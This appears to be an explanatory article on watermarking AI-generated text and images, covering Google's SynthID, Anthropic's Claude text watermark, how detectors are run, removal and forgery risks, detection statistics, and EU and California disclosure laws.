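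The watermark doesn't seem to make the writing worse. Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked answers from its Gemini chatbot, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by no more than 0.02%. Few people rate answers, but a side-by-side test with 3,000 questions also showed no significant difference.

### Marks in finished images

SynthID marks an image after a generator has made it, so Google can use one system for all its image generators, including future ones. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the two neural networks that Google trained for SynthID. An encoder makes tiny changes to the finished image, and a decoder looks for those changes later.

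During training, the decoder had to find the mark in cropped, compressed or otherwise altered images, while the encoder had to keep its changes invisible. These aims conflict because a stronger mark survives more editing but is easier to see. Plain logos and black-and-white pictures are especially hard to mark invisibly.

The mark can also carry a short message. SynthID-O, a version for other companies, fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels, which is more than enough to identify the company whose generator made the image. Claude's text watermark carries no information about the user or the conversation.

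### No certificate to revoke

| | Signed record | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the check | Valid or invalid, with the signer's certificate | A score, which the detector's owner turns into "yes", "no" or "unsure" |
| Effect of one changed pixel or word | Breaks the signature | Almost none |
| Who can check it | Anyone, with the public key | Anyone the detector's owner allows |
| Who can make one | The holder of the private key | For SynthID text, anyone with the detection key |
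| Remedy after a theft | The CA can revoke the certificate | A new key, for new content only |

In the text version of SynthID, the same key makes and detects the marks. If someone stole Anthropic's key, they could produce text that the detector would attribute to Claude. Anthropic could switch to a new key for future text, but it couldn't re-mark the old text, which is in other people's emails, essays and websites.

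If the detector still accepted the old key, it would then accept the thief's forgeries too, but without that key it would no longer recognise anything Claude had written before the switch. SynthID's text watermark has no date, unlike a signed photograph with a trusted time stamp, so nobody could use it to separate text from before the theft from text made afterwards.

Images have a related problem even without a theft. Gowal and colleagues point out that Google can update the decoder at any time, but a weakness in the encoder stays in every image it has already marked. The decoder also has to keep recognising marks from old encoders for as long as those images circulate.

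### Secret detectors and open ones

If a company keeps its detector private, outsiders can't check how often it is wrong. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes the company's text detector as being in private preview for eligible organisations, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational institutions.

Suppose a university runs a student's essay through the detector and gets a high score. The student may have written the essay in Spanish and asked Claude to translate it. The mark would then be genuine, because Claude chose every English word. Or the result may be a false alarm. The university can test more essays to see how the detector behaves, but the student can't, because only organisations have access.

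Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about press releases that a person drafts and Claude cleans up, translates or formats. Anthropic replies that when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the writer's and there may be too few changes to detect. This seems right for light proofreading, but it doesn't help people who use Claude to translate or heavily rewrite their own work. Anthropic accepts that the watermark can't distinguish heavy editing from original writing.

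An open detector has the opposite weakness, because a forger can use it to check whether an attack has worked. He might want to remove the mark from a fake, or add one to a genuine photograph so that, for example, a politician can dismiss real evidence of a bribe as AI-made. Gowal and colleagues consider removal particularly easy once the detection model itself is public.

As a compromise, Google has let anyone submit files to its SynthID Detector website since October 2026 but keeps the decoder on its own servers. Outsiders can test the detector, for instance by uploading a thousand of their own photographs and counting the false alarms. Google can slow forgers down by limiting how many queries each person makes. In *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, Simons (2026) objects that users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. A picture editor with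 a leaked photograph may also not want to send it to Google. No widely used watermark can be checked the way a browser can check a website's signature, without contacting anyone else.

### Watermarks that anyone could check

Cryptographers have proposed hiding a digital signature inside the content. The company would sign a summary of the text or image with its private key, then spread the bits of the signature across the word choices or pixels. Anyone could extract the bits and check them with the public key, but that key would not help them forge a new signature. The company could also have a certificate for the key, which a CA could revoke.

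The main difficulty with putting a signature in a watermark is space. The smallest signatures in common use take 512 bits, post-quantum ones need far more, and SynthID-O holds only 136. A signature is also useless if one bit is wrong. If each of 512 bits had a 99% chance of surviving compression, all of them would survive in only about 0.6% of images. Error correction can repair some damage, but it adds more bits. In text, even at one bit per token, a signature would need more than 500 tokens before any error correction.

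The summary is also difficult to design, because it has to stay the same when someone resizes the picture but differ for a different picture, so that a forger can't copy the signature onto it. A forger could still use a public check to confirm that he had removed a mark. These designs therefore look more promising for proving that long documents came from a particular company than for catching AI images on social media.

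Gowal and colleagues suggest a simpler defence against forged marks. The company keeps a compact description of every image it generates, and the detector accepts a mark only if the image also matches one of them. A genuine photograph with a forged mark should fail, because the generator never made it. The database would be a bit like a certificate log that only the company can read. It is expensive to keep, and false matches become more common as it grows, so the company would probably have to delete old entries.

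### Everyday edits and deliberate attacks

Image watermarks now survive ordinary handling fairly well. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O against several published systems, using 30 common changes such as crops, rotations, filters and added text. With every detector set to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O missed the fewest marks, and people found it the least visible. Google DeepMind was testing its own product, and most researchers can't repeat the comparison because only the company's partners can get the model.

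Deliberate attacks are much harder to withstand. According to the paper, perfect security is impossible, and training detectors against the worst case remains largely unsolved. Google aims to make attacks slow and expensive for people without access to the models.

Watermarks in text are more fragile because people can reword the text. Anthropic expects its mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and says that translation and paraphrasing, among other things, can remove it. A detector will therefore catch many people who paste in AI text without thinking, but far fewer who are trying to hide it. Soft-fail revocation checks had a similar flaw, since an attacker could get around them by blocking the check. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may also steal or imitate a watermark's pattern.

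### Who marks and who can check

By October 2026, SynthID watermarks were in more than 180 billion pieces of content, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Google's own figure in May was 100 billion images and videos.

| Company | What it marks | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, video, audio and Gemini's text | Anyone with an accepted login, for images, video and audio |
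| OpenAI | Images, with SynthID and Content Credentials | Anyone, through OpenAI's website or Google's |
| Apple | Image Playground pictures and some AI-edited photos, from iOS 27.2 | Google's website "soon" |
| NVIDIA and Kakao | AI-generated media, including NVIDIA's Cosmos video | Google's website |
| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models | Eligible organisations |

The Apple entry comes from Chawake (2026), *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone*, and the list of partners comes from Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. The voice company ElevenLabs is also adopting SynthID.

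Image watermark detection now works across several companies. Until October, someone with a suspicious picture had to check for Google's watermarks with Gemini and for OpenAI's on OpenAI's website. Google's website now detects both. It can also highlight the part of an image that carries the watermark, which helps if someone has used AI to remove a lamp post from a genuine photograph.

Text detection is still separate for each company. Anthropic and Google use versions of the same method with different keys, so neither can recognise the other's text. A teacher checking an essay would have to query every company, and the false alarms would add up. If ten independent detectors each had a false alarm rate of 1%, almost one in ten essays by honest students would trigger at least one.

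Few people check for watermarks. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* reported in May that people had used Gemini's verification 50 million times, about once for every 2,000 marked images and videos. Google has since added checks to Search and Chrome, but users still have to request them. Gowal and colleagues expect software to do most of the checking, with social networks and search engines scanning uploads. Google now sells a detection service for this, which insurers could use to look for fake photographs of damage.

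### Ten thousand images

Suppose a social network scans 10,000 images, of which 1,000 are AI-made. Half of the AI-made images carry a watermark. The detector finds 90% of the marked images and wrongly flags 1% of the unmarked ones.

| | AI-made | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 455 | 90 | 545 |
| Not flagged | 545 | 8,910 | 9,455 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

The detector correctly finds 450 marked images and flags five unmarked AI images by mistake. About 83% of the flagged images are AI-made. Of the images it doesn't flag, 545, or 5.8%, are AI-made. Before the scan, any given image had a 10% chance of being AI-made, so the lack of a flag cuts that chance by less than half.

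A better detector would barely lower the share of AI images among those it doesn't flag. Even one that made no mistakes would miss the 500 AI images without a watermark, which would be 5.3% of the unflagged images. If generators marked 95% of AI images instead of half, the share would fall to 1.6% even with the original detector. Like a missing EV badge, a missing watermark means little while so many AI images have none.

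Unlike someone making birthday cards, someone faking a war photograph has a reason to avoid a generator that marks its images. The share of fakes among unflagged pictures that could do serious harm may therefore be well above the 5.8% average.

The reliability of a flag depends more on the false alarm rate. Simons writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that a file is AI-made. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag about 460 images, and 98% of them would be AI-made, which is close to a guarantee. But if the false alarm rate were 1% and only 100 of the 10,000 images were AI-made, fewer than a third of the flagged images would be AI-made. A social network should therefore report that it found a watermark, and not say that an image without one is real.

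### What European and Californian law require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output as artificial in a form that software can detect. People and companies that publish deepfakes must label them. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment kept that date for new systems but gave those already on the market more time to comply. By early December, Anthropic listed text watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3, although on six older models the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings.

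The Act doesn't specify a method, but a voluntary code sets out practical steps. The European Commission announced the code on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Its layered approach combines signed metadata with other marks, according to *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them.

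California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), it covers publicly accessible AI services with more than one million monthly visitors or users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The Act doesn't cover text, which may be part of why the public can check AI images but not AI essays.

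Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) adds that, from 1 January 2027, large online platforms will have to look for provenance data in what people upload and show users what they find. This could make more difference than further improving the detectors, since viewers would no longer have to investigate for themselves.

### What a company gains or loses by marking

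Before these laws, a company that marked its text risked losing customers to one that didn't. In 2024 OpenAI was divided over whether to release a text watermark that had been ready for about a year, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. Some users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text. When Anthropic announced its watermark in 2026, TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* included a prediction that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers".

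A rule that applies to every competitor removes much of the risk of losing customers over watermarks. A common deadline reduced the same kind of risk for CAs that had to log their certificates. A customer who leaves Claude because of its watermark can't avoid watermarks by switching to another company that follows the EU rules. Companies also benefit from watermarking because they can recognise their own output when they collect training data from the web, and because their business customers need marked output to meet their own legal duties.

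PPC Land reports that companies that break the EU rules could be fined up to 3% of turnover, which would be $3 billion for a company that takes in $100 billion a year. The European Commission says that for companies that signed the code, enforcement will focus on whether they follow it. That makes their obligations more predictable, and probably explains why Google signed while openly criticising parts of the rules. California's penalty is far smaller. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so one continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year.

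### Why nobody can refuse an unmarked picture

Chrome could block sites with unlogged certificates because every honest site could get a logged one. A social network can't block every picture without a watermark, because genuine photographs don't have one either. Chrome's rule required honest sites to carry the evidence, whereas a watermark works only if the maker of a possible fake has added it.

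Regulators therefore have to deal with the companies that make the generators. To check a well-known service, regulators can create images with it and test them for a mark, much as outsiders searched the logs for faulty certificates. But if they find a harmful picture with no mark, they may not be able to tell which generator made it. The picture could have come from a company that broke the law or from one whose mark someone else removed, or it could be real.

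A regulator is also much slower than a browser's automatic check, because it has to investigate, hear the company's defence and perhaps go to court. The threat of enforcement should still work on large companies with offices and customers in Europe, because these companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose. It will do little to stop a small, anonymous image service that moves to a new domain whenever someone complains.

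### Models that people run themselves

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the model. SynthID watermarks text as the program picks each token, and it watermarks images after they are finished. Both steps are separate from the model's weights, so someone who runs the model on his own computer can leave them out.

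Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on open models is difficult. A developer can include marking software with the model and turn it on by default, which would cover users who never change the settings. The developer could also try to train the mark into the weights, but users can train the model further, which may weaken the mark. Publishing a detector for such a mark helps an attacker even more.

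California regulates the distributors instead. According to the National Law Review, the amended Act also bars websites that offer source code or model weights for download from knowingly offering a generator that leaves out the required disclosures. There are few large sites of this kind, so regulating them is more practical than regulating millions of users, and a model removed from them is harder for a casual user to find. But people who have already downloaded a model can keep using and sharing it, and nobody can disable their copies the way a browser maker can disable a CA's certificates.
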